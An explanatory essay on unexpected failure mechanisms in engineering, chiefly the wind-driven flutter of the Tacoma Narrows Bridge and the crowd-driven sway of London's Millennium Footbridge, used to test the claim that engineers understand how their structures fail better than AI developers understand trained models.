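# Unexpected failure mechanisms in mature engineering, and what they imply for the comparison with AI

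## Failure mechanisms, new design regimes and the comparison with AI

A failure mechanism is the physical or causal process that makes a part or structure fail, such as corrosion or the slow growth of a crack under repeated loads. Engineers in long-established fields know many such processes and design against them, but processes they did not expect have repeatedly caused failures. Wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State in 1940, four months after it opened. In 2000, crowds walking across London's new Millennium Footbridge made it sway. A British reactor at Windscale caught fire in 1957 while its operators were releasing energy that radiation had stored in its graphite. Jet-engine discs, carbon-fibre structures, high-strength steels, concretes, tin-plated electronics and memory chips have all failed in unexpected ways too, usually after designers moved to a new size,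 material, process or environment.

These episodes are relevant to a current argument about artificial intelligence, in which mature engineering is the example of a field where engineers understand how their products fail. Testing that argument requires some vocabulary and a little mechanics.

### Modes and mechanisms

Reliability engineers distinguish the form of a failure from the process that causes it. Rausand gives the standard international definitions in *Failures and Failure Classification*. A failure mode is the way a failure shows itself on the failed item. For a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute, the modes include delivering nothing, too little, too much or a fluctuating amount. A failure mechanism is the "physical, chemical or other process" that led to the failure, such as corrosion, erosion or fatigue. Rausand says it is wrong to list corrosion as a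 mode because the word doesn't describe a lost function. Usage is looser in practice, and IEEE's reference page *Equipment failure* lists both corrosion and wear as modes.

The distinction matters because a complete list of failure modes can still omit the mechanism that causes the failure. According to IEEE's *Failure Modes*, US military programmes of the 1950s and 1960s required contractors to list every failure mode they anticipated in a weapon's components. Makers of aircraft, cars, chips and medical devices now use the methods that grew out of this requirement. An engineer can easily list "the deck collapses" for any bridge, but it is harder to know which processes could cause the collapse, and at what load or wind speed.

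### Stress, fatigue and inspection

Stress is force divided by the area that carries it. Each metal has a yield stress, above which it stays bent, and a higher ultimate stress, at which it breaks. In the simplest kind of design, an engineer estimates the largest load a part will carry and makes the part thick enough to keep the stress below those limits.

That simple check misses fatigue, which is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too small to break the part on its own. Stress concentrates at the tip of a crack, so each load cycle can lengthen the crack slightly. The remaining sound metal carries more and more stress until an ordinary load breaks it. The number of cycles matters as well as the size of the load. NASA gives the usual design life of a commercial airliner as 75,000 take-offs and landings over 30 years.

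Engineers manage fatigue partly by looking for cracks with non-destructive inspection, which examines a part without damaging it, for instance with ultrasound, X-rays or a dye that seeps into surface cracks. Under an approach aircraft engineers call damage tolerance, the designer assumes that cracks will exist. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, gives two ways to meet the damage tolerance requirement. Either routine inspection finds any crack before it dangerously weakens the part, or an initial crack cannot grow to a dangerous size during the service life. Both depend on knowing the failure mechanism. Engineers cannot set the interval between inspections without knowing how fast cracks grow, and a method that detects only surface cracks will miss damage that starts deep inside.

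Inspection also depends on people passing on what they see. After the King Street Bridge in Melbourne failed in 1962, some of the cracks in its steel girders turned out to have paint in them. Blockley (1980) suggests in *The Nature of Structural Design and Safety* that a report from the painters might have prevented the collapse.

### What a safety factor covers

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a part should survive to the load it is expected to carry. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) gives the example of a bridge with a factor of 2, which should, by calculation, resist twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, but numerical safety factors are more recent. Hansson traces the term to an 1858 book by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine, and notes that the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension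 in the 1860s.

Modern structural codes split the factor into parts. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe the method with a function g, which is zero or positive whenever the structure is safe. It depends on loads S and resistances R. The designer multiplies each load by a factor γ_S and divides each resistance by a factor γ_R, both at least 1, and then checks that the result is still safe:

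g(S·γ_S, R/γ_R) ≥ 0

In the simplest case this means S·γ_S ≤ R/γ_R. BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the European basis of design, recommends load factors of 1.35 for permanent loads, such as a building's own weight, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as wind.

These numbers come mostly from practice. For most of the factors in the European codes, the main method was "calibration to a long experience of building tradition", with statistical analysis as the alternative. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace the aircraft factor of 1.5 to US military requirements of the early 1930s. Aeroplanes with roughly that margin were already flying safely, and the factor was kept as experience accumulated. It also had to be low enough to keep aircraft from becoming too heavy. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4 per cent of an aircraft's structural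 weight.

Specialists disagree about whether a safety factor protects against mechanisms nobody has thought of. Hansson lists five things that safety factors should compensate for: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory of a failure mechanism, "possibly unknown failure mechanisms" and human error. Zipay and colleagues, writing as NASA engineers, define the factor's purpose much more narrowly. Their factor covers loads above the design limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed. It does not cover a mistaken analysis, a poor design or a manufacturing fault, and they consider it luck if the factor saves a structure with one of these problems.

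A safety factor multiplies quantities that are already in the function g. Suppose an unsuspected process weakens a beam by a fifth and then stops. A beam with a true margin of 1.5 can lose a third of its strength and still carry its design load, so it survives, and perhaps nobody ever learns of the process. If the weakening continues, as with a growing crack, the margin delays failure. But if the failure depends on something that g leaves out, such as the chemistry of the surrounding air or the way a structure moves in the wind, a larger multiplier on the load may not help. That is why, as Hansson also points out, engineers usually set each factor against a particular mechanism, with one for permanent bending and another for fatigue.

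A safety margin can still protect against unknown dangers. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that it remains indispensable for dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability. But it is a crude protection, and its size doesn't measure how much the designers know.

### Design regimes

A design regime is the range of sizes, materials, loads and environments within which a field's rules have been tested. Codes are based on experience within that range. Köhler (2020), in *Calibration*, describes structural standards as simple rules that represent current best practice and generally apply to regular structures. Some boundaries are explicit. For example, the draft of the newer European basis of design, in UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990*, makes its rules conditional on competent construction, suitable materials, adequate maintenance and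 use in line with the design assumptions. Other boundaries are harder to see because the people who wrote the rule never encountered the conditions in which it fails.

Tests have a similar limit. Under BSI's text, a test plan should describe the expected modes of failure, and pilot tests should come first if there is serious doubt about which modes are critical. This is sound practice, but it works best for failures that someone has already imagined. The code's target failure probability for an ordinary building over 50 years is slightly less than 1 in 10,000, but the text describes such figures as notional. They are used to compare designs and leave out human error, which strongly affects the real failure rate.

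The Dee Bridge, a railway bridge in Chester, England, that failed in 1847, shows how a design can enter a new regime without anyone noticing. Its designer, Robert Stephenson, sized its cast-iron girders with a formula that the engineer Eaton Hodgkinson had derived from tests on almost perfectly straight beams no more than 10 feet long. Engineers had built about 60 similar structures since 1831, and the Dee spans, at 98 feet, were the longest. Foundries could barely cast girders of that size, and Stephenson had to accept some as much as 3 inches out of straight. Blockley thinks the girders probably failed by buckling sideways and twisting, which engineers of the time neither understood nor expected. The effect was too small to matter in beams as short as Hodgkinson's.

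For his 1977 doctoral thesis, Paul Sibly studied collapses of this sort in four types of large metal bridge. He and his adviser, A. C. Walker, noticed that the failures had come roughly 30 years apart, according to American Scientist. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) reports that each followed a period of longer spans, more slender decks, growing confidence in analysis or shrinking safety factors, and that there were typically warning signs that got little attention.

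However, Sibly started from collapses, so his pattern cannot show how often engineers stretch a design without causing one. Stretched designs often succeed. Blockley cites Thomas Telford's Menai Bridge in Wales, which used a new structural form and uncertain materials, with hardly any theory to guide the design. The bridge had vibration problems after it opened, which Telford was able to deal with.

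### Damping, and how it turns negative

Vibration deserves a closer look because it offers a clear case of a failure that extra strength does little to prevent. The usual starting point is a mass on a spring:

m x″ + c x′ + k x = F

Here x is the distance from the rest position, x′ the velocity and x″ the acceleration. The mass is m, the stiffness k and the outside force F. The term c x′ is damping, a resistance proportional to velocity that comes from friction and similar losses. Without an outside force or damping, the mass swings at its natural frequency, (1/2π)√(k/m) cycles per second, which rises with stiffness and falls with mass.

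The energy of the motion changes at the rate F x′ − c x′². When c is positive, the second term always removes energy, and a disturbed structure comes to rest unless F puts energy back. In ordinary resonance, F is a periodic external force, which has the greatest effect when its frequency matches the structure's natural frequency. The motion then grows until damping removes energy as fast as the force supplies it.

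Negative damping needs no outside rhythm. It is a force that feeds energy into a vibration in step with its velocity. Write that force as F = b x′ and move it to the left-hand side:

m x″ + (c − b) x′ + k x = 0

The size of the swing is now proportional to e^(−(c − b)t/2m). While c is larger than b, the swing dies away. Once b exceeds c, total damping is negative, so the exponent is positive and even the smallest disturbance grows exponentially. *Self-oscillation* (Jenkins, 2011) gives the violin as an everyday example. The bow moves steadily, but the friction between bow and string weakens as they slide past each other faster. Friction therefore adds more energy when the string moves with the bow than it removes when the string moves back.

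A delay can have the same effect. Jenkins traces this idea to the astronomer George Airy, who in 1830 modelled the vocal cords with a restoring force that depended on their position a moment earlier. If a force −h x acts a short time τ late, it is approximately −h x + hτ x′, and the added term pushes in the direction of motion. Air flowing past a moving object also takes time to adjust.

Extra strength helps little when total damping is negative. Critical damping is the least damping that prevents a disturbed structure from swinging. If total damping is minus 1 per cent of critical, each swing is about 6.5 per cent larger than the one before, and the motion doubles in 11 cycles. Making the structure able to survive twice the movement therefore lets it last only 11 more cycles, unless something else halts the growth, as often happens. Jenkins explains that the simple equation stops holding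 once the motion is large, and other effects then set its final size. These effects give a violin its steady note, but in a bridge the final motion may be more than the deck can bear. The remedy is to add damping or change the shape or stiffness so that total damping stays positive.

### The claim about AI, and what to ask of each case

The claim under test is that engineers know how their structures fail, while developers of trained AI systems do not know how theirs will. Current AI models get their behaviour from training on data, and no engineer specifies their inner workings part by part. In the essay *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer writes that safety engineers usually have "years if not decades of historical data and detailed causal models", while the leading AI companies have benchmarks, which are standard tests of what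 a model can do. The essay was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superhuman AI under present conditions. The claim is about the mechanisms behind failures, since AI developers can already name many failure modes, from false answers to leaked secrets. Engineering history can test only the half of the claim that concerns engineers, because an unexpected bridge failure does not show how well anyone understands a neural network.

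Five questions, put to every case, make that test possible.

1. What changed in the design? The answer may be a longer span, a new alloy, a different manufacturing process or a new environment, and it shows where the design left its tested regime.

2. What did people already know? Blockley separates failures from behaviour that existing technology understood poorly from failures in which the designer overlooked something well understood. He adds that even in the poorly understood cases, specialists or another discipline may have had part of the answer.

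3. What precursor appeared? A precursor is a measurable sign that a mechanism is at work before it does serious harm. Someone also has to recognise it. On the drilling rig Trans Ocean III, which sank in 1974, the wedges that held the legs worked loose with loud groans, and the crew took the noise for normal.

4. How long did the explanation take? The clock runs from the first known failure to an account of the mechanism that specialists broadly accept, which may come well after a repair that works.

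5. What remains unexplained? Engineers can keep a mechanism under control, by adding dampers or inspecting more often, while they still disagree about its physics.

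## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge and wind-driven flutter

Clark Eldridge, the state's engineer for the Tacoma crossing, first designed a conventional suspension bridge, with trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the deck. This design would have cost $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a New York consultant who had worked on the Golden Gate Bridge, proposed replacing the trusses with solid steel girders only 8 feet deep. *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* (Cheruku, 2018) puts the cost of his version at $6.4 million.

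The saving rested on deflection theory, then the usual method for designing long suspension bridges. Older calculations used the shape of the unloaded bridge. Deflection theory allows for the way the cables change shape under traffic, which lets them carry load that the older method assigned to the deck. In simplified form, a load p on each foot of deck pushes it down by a distance y, where

EI y⁗ − 2H y″ = p

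EI is the bending stiffness of the deck, H is the tension in each of the two main cables, and each dash marks a derivative along the span. If the deck bends into waves of length λ, the girders resist in proportion to EI(2π/λ)⁴ and the cables in proportion to 2H(2π/λ)². Tension rises with the weight and length of the span, so on a long, heavy bridge the cables provide most of the resistance to long waves, and deeper girders add little.

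This calculation is sound for steady loads, but the equation has no term for velocity, so it can't show whether a vibration will die away or grow. A lighter deck also lowers H, the stiffness that was supposed to make deep trusses unnecessary. According to the American Physical Society, Moisseiff and his colleague Frederick Lienhard assumed that wind would push the bridge only sideways and that the cables could absorb the pressure.

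The table compares the original Tacoma Narrows Bridge with its replacement and with the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened three years before the original. Widths are measured between the main cables. The Golden Gate's width and depth are calculated from its span and the ratios Cheruku gives.

| Bridge | Main span (ft) | Width (ft) | Girder or truss depth (ft) | Span ÷ width | Span ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
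| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 | 39 | 8 | 72 | 350 |
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 4,200 | about 90 | 25 | 47 | 168 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1950 | 2,800 | 60 | 33 | 47 | 85 |

The 1940 span also weighed less than a third as much per foot as the Golden Gate's. Engineers had built longer bridges, but no earlier bridge of this length had been nearly as flexible.

### 7 November 1940

The deck began to move up and down during construction. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* reports that some workmen chewed lemons to ward off seasickness. After the opening, the largest waves in the deck reached about 5 feet from crest to trough, according to *Twin Views of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* (Fuller, Lang and Lang, 2000). Wind speed was a poor guide to their size. Waves of several feet sometimes appeared in winds of 3 or 4 miles an hour, while the deck sometimes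 stayed still in winds of 35 miles an hour.

Engineers tried hydraulic buffers at the towers, cables tying the side spans to the ground, and diagonal ties between the main cables and the middle of the deck. None of these stopped the main span from moving. The state's engineers told newspapers that the bounce was normal.

On the morning of 7 November, a south-westerly wind blew broadside against the bridge, reaching 38 miles an hour by 7:30. Eldridge drove across at about 8:30 and found the motion milder than on other days. An hour later the wind had reached 42 miles an hour, and Burt Farquharson, a University of Washington professor whom the state had hired to study the problem, arrived to film the deck. The deck was rippling in eight or nine segments, about 3 feet from crest to trough, at roughly 37 cycles a minute.

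At 10:03 the deck suddenly began to twist about its centre line, with the two halves of the span tilting in opposite directions. The frequency dropped to 14 cycles a minute and later to 12. Within four minutes the motion was enormous. Published estimates of the greatest tilt range from 35 to 45 degrees. Leonard Coatsworth, a newspaper editor, had just driven onto the span. He crawled off, leaving his daughter's dog in the car. Officials closed the bridge.

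A large piece of the roadway fell at about 10:30. At 10:55 Farquharson went out along the centre line, where the deck moved least, and tried to rescue the dog, which bit him. Seven minutes later a 600-foot length of roadway dropped into the water, and by 11:10 most of the main span had fallen, with the dog the only casualty.

On video, the famous film of the bridge shows it twisting faster than it did. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, found that technicians had transferred footage shot at 16 frames a second as if it had been shot at 24. Viewers therefore see 18 cycles a minute, whereas Farquharson timed 12 with a stopwatch.

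Accounts also conflict on whether the wind was exceptional. Fuller and colleagues describe it as the strongest the bridge had experienced, but WSDOT reports that the deck had stayed steady in autumn storms of more than 50 miles an hour. If WSDOT is correct, wind speed alone can't explain why the bridge fell that morning.

### Why resonance does not fit

The *New York Times* attributed the collapse to resonance two days later. A classroom film and a widely used physics textbook repeated the explanation in the 1960s, as Olson and colleagues describe. A steady wind can supply the repeating force that resonance needs through vortex shedding. As air passes a blunt object, swirls called vortices break away from its upper and lower edges in turn, pushing the object up and down. Their frequency is

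f = S U / D

where U is the wind speed, D the depth of the object facing the wind and S the Strouhal number, a constant that depends on the object's shape. Cheruku uses a Strouhal number of 0.11 for the Tacoma deck. A wind of 42 miles an hour is 61.6 feet a second, and the girders were 8 feet deep, so

f = 0.11 × 61.6 / 8 ≈ 0.85 cycles a second

Published accounts round this to 1. The deck twisted at 14 and then 12 cycles a minute, or 0.23 and 0.20 cycles a second, so the vortices arrived about four times too fast. They would have matched the slower twisting only if the wind had fallen to about 10 miles an hour.

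Gusts come at irregular intervals, so they can't supply the regular force that resonance requires. Green and Unruh (2006) point out in *The failure of the Tacoma Bridge* that resonance could have produced such a huge response only with very light damping and a correspondingly exact match of frequencies. Resonance should also peak at one wind speed and weaken above it, but the engineers K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan argued in a 1991 article in the *American Journal of Physics* that the amplification of the twisting kept rising with wind speed.

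Vortex shedding may still account for the months of bouncing. Vortices can lock on to a structure's natural frequency, but the resulting vibration is usually self-limiting. Cheruku cites Billah for the view that this happened at Tacoma before the morning of the collapse.

### How the wind fed the twisting

Billah and Scanlan attributed the collapse to flutter, a form of negative damping in which the structure's own motion creates the air forces that enlarge it. For a deck twisted through an angle θ, the equation of motion is

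I θ″ + 2Iζω θ′ + k θ = M

I is the deck's rotational inertia per foot, k its twisting stiffness, ω its natural frequency in radians a second and ζ its structural damping as a fraction of critical damping. M is the wind's twisting force. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, gives a general expression for M, and the part that depends on twisting is

M = ½ρU²B² [K A₂* (Bθ′/U) + K² A₃* θ], with K = Bω/U

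Here ρ is the density of air and B the width of the deck. A₂* and A₃* are flutter derivatives, numbers that engineers measure in a wind tunnel for each shape of deck. The A₃* term acts like a change in stiffness. The A₂* term is proportional to the twisting velocity θ′, so it belongs with the damping. Moving it to the left-hand side gives a total damping coefficient of

2Iζω − ½ρB⁴ω A₂*

The structural part of the damping is always positive, but the aerodynamic part depends on the wind, because A₂* changes with the number of deck widths of air that pass during one cycle. For the Tacoma deck, A₂* was negative in a light wind, so the air helped to damp the twisting. Above a critical wind speed, A₂* became positive. Once A₂* exceeds 4Iζ/(ρB⁴), total damping is negative and any small twist grows.

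The equation doesn't explain why the air behaves like this. Allan Larsen offered a physical account in *Aerodynamics of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* in 2000, and Green and Unruh set out its steps. As the windward edge rises through the level position, a vortex forms on top of the deck behind the solid girder. The low pressure inside it pulls the windward half upwards, the way it is already moving, which adds energy to the motion. The vortex then drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind speed and, once past the centre line, pulls up on the leeward half. If the windward edge has started to fall by then, the leeward half is rising, and the vortex adds energy again. Half a cycle later, the same sequence begins on the underside.

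Whether the deck gains energy overall depends on how long a vortex takes to cross it compared with P, the time of one full twisting cycle. The crossing takes 4B/U seconds, where B is the deck's width and U is the wind speed. If this equals P, the energy gains and losses cancel, and in a faster wind the gains exceed the losses. The threshold is therefore at about UP/B = 4, which is consistent with wind-tunnel measurements. For a 39-foot deck and a five-second cycle, the threshold wind speed is about 21 miles an hour, half the speed on 7 November.

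Larsen's account fits the wind-tunnel data near the threshold but not in stronger winds, including the wind that destroyed the bridge. Green and Unruh improved the fit by letting the vortex grow while the edge rises and by adding a broader area of low pressure behind the girder. They chose the relative weight of the two effects from computer simulations and scaled the result to the data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The film gives some independent support, because dust from the crumbling roadway shows a large vortex crossing the deck and passing the centre line in less than one cycle.

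### The inquiry and the remaining dispute

Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) published the main idea within five months of the collapse, in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, their report of 28 March to the US Federal Works Agency. For their inquiry, a Professor Dunn at the California Institute of Technology set a model section of the deck twisting in a wind tunnel. Above a critical wind speed, its damping turned negative and the twisting grew exponentially. The board also judged resonance with vortices "very improbable", and thought it more accurate to say that the bridge's motion determined the vortices than the reverse.

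Their formal conclusions were much less clear. STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints all fifteen. The board found the bridge well designed against steady forces and blamed the failure on its extraordinary flexibility and small capacity to absorb dynamic forces. It attributed the vertical motion to turbulence and concluded that twisting oscillations, once started, tend to grow in higher winds. Green and Unruh suggest that physicists neglected the report partly because it left the physical origin of the negative damping unclear.

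Before the collapse, Farquharson had built a model of the whole bridge and a 1:20 model of a length of deck, and under some conditions the whole-bridge model twisted. He later told reporters his team had said that if the real bridge ever moved like that, "it would be the end of the bridge". He finished the study on 2 November and recommended either cutting holes in the girders or covering them with curved steel fairings to deflect the wind. The state chose fairings and was drafting the contract on the day of the collapse. The fairings might not have saved the bridge, since the federal board found some evidence that they would have made the twisting worse. Fuller and colleagues report that later tests favoured the holes.

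Specialists still disagree about what started the twisting at 10:03. The deck had stood in winds well above 21 miles an hour for months without twisting, so something must have been restraining this motion. The board credited the diagonal ties at mid-span, which resisted the tilting of the deck's two halves in opposite directions. It was "reasonably certain" that the first failure was a slip of the band that fastened the ties to the north cable. Fuller and colleagues describe a 42-inch stretch of that cable where the sliding band had broken 500 wires. The damage proves that the band slid, but not that it slid before the twisting began.

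Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, argue that the trigger was in the structure itself. In their model, which leaves out wind and damping, vertical waves above a certain size become unstable and suddenly pass their energy into twisting. They report this for waves with eight or nine nodes and an amplitude of about 4 metres, which they say matches the motion on the day of the collapse. But the waves Farquharson measured that morning had an amplitude of only about half a metre. Unless the waves grew greatly just before the twisting began, the model needs far more vertical motion than the bridge had.

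Flutter theory accounts well for an hour of violent twisting in a steady wind, but it doesn't by itself explain the switch from vertical waves to twisting. The mathematician Joseph McKenna objects that Billah and Scanlan explained how small twists grow, when witnesses saw large vertical waves turn into large twists almost at once. His suggestion that hangers going slack let the deck jump to a larger motion is weaker, because Farquharson, who was standing on the deck, reported that they were not slack.

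### What engineers already knew

Fuller and colleagues list ten suspension bridges that failed between 1818 and 1889 under wind or other oscillating forces. The longest spanned 1,260 feet. Some had twisted as the Tacoma bridge later did. *Structural instability of nonlinear plates modelling suspension bridges* (2015) reproduces a drawing of the Brighton Chain Pier in England, which collapsed in 1836. John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 to be stable in wind, and for some decades other engineers also built stiff, heavy bridges.

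Engineers in the 1930s may have remembered these failures but thought them irrelevant to modern bridges. According to WSDOT, the leading designers of the time blamed the old collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. The federal board wrote that nobody had realised that forces which wrecked much lighter and shorter bridges could affect one as large as Tacoma. J. K. Finch, a Columbia University professor who reviewed the earlier failures four months after Tacoma's collapse, concluded that such motions "had simply been forgotten", which may be too simple. Tacoma combined a modern span with the flexibility of the early bridges, so the old mechanism recurred.

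Aeronautical engineers knew far more about flutter than bridge designers did. It had shaken the wings and tails of First World War aircraft, and by the mid-1930s they had a mathematical theory of it for thin wings. In 1932 J. P. Den Hartog had explained how a steady wind makes ice-covered power lines gallop. Bridge designers could have borrowed the idea of negative damping and the practice of testing for it, but there was no ready formula for a bridge deck. When Friedrich Bleich applied wing theory to the Tacoma collapse in 1948, Scanlan considered it a clear misapplication, because air separates from a blunt deck in ways the theory leaves out.

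The Tacoma engineers also had a recent warning. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, another Moisseiff design, opened in April 1939, and by that summer they had heard rumours of waves in its deck. When they asked Moisseiff, he confirmed that two of his latest bridges moved in this way, though much less. David Steinman, a rival designer, wrote in 1954 that he had offered the Tacoma engineers his findings on the problem and that they had turned him down, but by then he had good reason to stress his foresight.

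### How wind-tunnel testing became standard

The University of Washington tested a flexible 1:50 model before engineers settled the design of the replacement bridge, which opened in October 1950. The new bridge has open trusses 33 feet deep and roadway gratings that let air through. According to STRUCTURE magazine, apart from the gratings, it resembles the suspension bridges built before deflection theory.

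Researchers also re-examined bridges already in use. In 1950s tests, a model section of the Golden Gate deck proved strongly unstable in twisting too, despite its deeper trusses. Engineers added a horizontal truss beneath the deck around 1955, but in 2002 Scanlan still rated the bridge's stability in a cross wind as only marginally acceptable.

Scanlan and his student John Tomko made such tests much more useful in 1971 with a method for measuring flutter derivatives. Engineers move a model section of deck in a wind tunnel and record how quickly the motion dies away or grows at each wind speed. They then add up the measured forces along the whole span, over dozens of its natural vibrations, to find the wind speed at which flutter would begin. For Japan's Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge, such calculations came within 10 per cent of the behaviour of a 1:100 model of the full span.

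That is a comparison with another model. A known weakness of small models is that the Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its viscosity, can be thousands of times too low in a wind tunnel. Engineers usually assume this matters little for decks with sharp edges, because the edges fix where the air separates, but Scanlan called the assumption mostly unverified.

Wind-tunnel tests are now routine for long bridges, and WSDOT reports that the US government requires them, with a three-dimensional model, for bridges built with federal money. When the state planned a second bridge at Tacoma, only 61 metres from the first, aerodynamic instability was again the main concern. *Tacoma Narrows 50 years later* (Irwin, Stoyanoff and colleagues, 2004) describes tests on section models and on full models that reproduced the bridges' flexibility. The tests had to show how each design behaved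 in the wind and how the air flowing past one bridge would affect the other.

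## The Millennium Bridge and sideways sway caused by crowds

By 2000, bridge designers routinely checked slender decks for wind-driven flutter. On London's Millennium Footbridge, the negative damping came from the people walking across it rather than the wind. The engineer Henry Petroski had extended Sibly and Walker's 30-year pattern of bridge failures to forecast another at about the time the footbridge opened.

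Two engineers from the consultancy Arup describe the design in *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, published in Ingenia. Arup, the architects Foster and Partners and the sculptor Anthony Caro won a competition launched in 1996. Boats had to pass underneath and height restrictions around St Paul's Cathedral applied above, so the designers chose an unusually flat suspension bridge, 333 metres long, with spans of 81, 144 and 108 metres. Its cables rise only 2.3 metres over the centre span. A flat cable needs far more tension than a deeply curved one to hold up the same weight, and these cables are under 22.5 million newtons of tension. That tension provides most of the bridge's stiffness, which is almost the same sideways as vertically.

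On 10 June 2000 up to 100,000 people crossed the Millennium Bridge, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. The deck swayed from side to side when the crowd was large and settled when people left or stopped walking. The south span swayed at 0.77 cycles per second (Hz) and the centre span at 0.49 Hz. The north span, at 1.05 Hz, moved less often. Carroll (2013), in *Crowd-induced lateral bridge vibration*, reports a maximum sideways displacement of around 70 millimetres. Peak acceleration, estimated from video, was between 2.0 and 2.5 metres per second squared, or a fifth to a quarter of gravity.

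Many people had to hold on to the balustrades. This limited the motion, because the deck gains energy only from people walking more or less normally. Vertical movement stayed within the range the designers had predicted. The bridge closed on 12 June.

### Arup's crowd tests

Arup first tested people walking on moving platforms at Imperial College and the University of Southampton, then ran tests on the bridge itself, starting with 100 people in July 2000. Newland, who served as independent adviser to the bridge's trust, describes the method in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*. A counted group walked back and forth across one span while the organisers gradually added people and recorded the deck's acceleration. The north span, which has room for about 700 people, was tested before it had any extra damping. Its sway grew only slightly until 166 people were walking, then increased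 so violently that the organisers stopped the test.

Arup calculated the walkers' force from the energy of the motion. Engineers had already measured the bridge's damping with a mechanical shaker, so they knew how quickly it removed energy. If the sway held steady or grew despite that loss, the walkers must have been supplying the difference. The average sideways force per person turned out to be roughly proportional to the deck's sideways velocity V:

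F = kV

This is negative damping. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give Arup's formula for the number of walkers that cancels a bridge's own damping:

N = 4πζfM / (μk)

As in the flutter equation, ζ is the fraction of critical damping. f is the frequency of the sway, and M is the modal mass, the effective mass taking part in it. The factor μ allows for people near the ends of a span, where the deck hardly moves. It is 0.5 for a crowd spread evenly along a span that sways in a single smooth curve. The numerator is the bridge's damping coefficient, and μk is the amount by which each walker reduces it. For design, Low and Burnton propose a k of 300 newtons for each metre per second of deck velocity.

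A later model of the bridge, in Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, uses a mass of 113,000 kilograms. Newland gives the original damping as typically 1 per cent of critical or less. With 1 per cent, the formula gives for the north span

N = 4π × 0.01 × 1.05 × 113,000 / (0.5 × 300) ≈ 99

This is well below the 166 people in the test. A k of about 180 would give 166, and if the damping was really below 1 per cent, k must have been lower still. The often-quoted threshold of about 165 is therefore a measurement from one span, and Arup's design value is more cautious. A delay before the sway started may explain part of the gap. Low and Burnton report that sway did not always begin as soon as the crowd passed the limit, as if it needed a trigger such as wind. They advise designers to assume that a trigger will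 occur.

The formula doesn't include the size of the sway, because doubling the sway quadruples both the energy that walkers supply and the energy that damping removes. Which of the two is larger depends only on the number of walkers. A bridge can therefore carry moderate crowds for years with hardly any sign of trouble, then sway badly on the first day that enough people walk on it, which for the Millennium Bridge was the day it opened.

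### Walkers in step

Arup's engineers thought the sway began when, by chance, enough people pushed the same way at once to move the deck slightly. In their explanation, people then found it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, so their pushes reinforced it and more people did the same. Arup called this synchronous lateral excitation.

Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, turned the idea into a mathematical model, borrowing from work on fireflies and neurons. Each walker pushes the deck alternately left and right with a force G sin θ, where θ marks the walker's position in the left-right cycle. For N walkers the equations are

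M X″ + B X′ + K X = G (sin θ₁ + … + sin θ_N)

θᵢ′ = ωᵢ + C A sin(ψ − θᵢ + α)

X is the sideways displacement of the deck, and M, B and K are the deck's mass, damping and stiffness. In the second equation, ωᵢ is walker i's natural rate, A and ψ are the size and timing of the sway, and α is a fixed lag. C measures how strongly the sway shifts a walker's steps.

While the crowd is small, people push at different times and their forces largely cancel. The bridge begins to sway, and walkers begin to fall into step, at a critical number

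N_c = (4ζ/π) × K / (G C P(ω₀))

where P(ω₀) measures how many people naturally walk at the bridge's own frequency, ω₀. The model reproduces the sudden onset in the north span test and Arup's finding that force rises with velocity. But nobody had measured C separately, so Strogatz and colleagues estimated it from the same crowd tests. The match with the critical number is therefore a fit and gives little independent support to the theory.

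The model also assumes that sway changes only the timing of a walker's push, not its strength, an assumption that later critics disputed. It implies that walkers who are out of step with the bridge add no energy on average, so the sway can't grow unless people synchronise.

### Walkers keeping their balance

The physicist Brian Josephson had offered another explanation four days after the opening. He compared the crowd to people standing up together in a small boat, whose attempts to keep their balance make the rocking worse. *Foot Force Models of Crowd Dynamics on a Wobbly Bridge* (Belykh, Jeter and Belykh, 2016) took an intermediate position. In its simulations, walkers locked into step once the sway was large, but they kept slipping out of time when the sway began. The paper concluded that it might be an oversimplification to call synchrony the initial cause.

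Five years later, Belykh and colleagues rejected outright the idea that synchronised walking caused the wobble. One of them, Allan McRobie, had proposed that explanation in *Millennial wobbles* (2000) and had helped to write the 2005 model.

The argument starts with two people who put a foot down at the same moment, one the left foot and the other the right. Each leg slopes outwards from the body, so the first person pushes the deck left and the second pushes it right. On a still deck the two forces cancel. If the deck moves left, it carries both feet with it. The first person's foot moves further out from the body, so the leg slopes more and pushes harder to the left. The second person's foot moves in under the body, so that leg pushes less to the right. The combined force then points left, the way the deck is moving, even though the two people are out of step.

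If each walker changes the bridge's damping by σ on average, a crowd of N changes the total from c₀ to c₀ + Nσ. When σ is negative, the total reaches zero at

N_crit = −c₀/σ

This is Arup's formula in other symbols, with c₀ = 4πζfM and σ = −μk. Both sides can therefore accept Arup's measured k, but they disagree about what people do to produce it.

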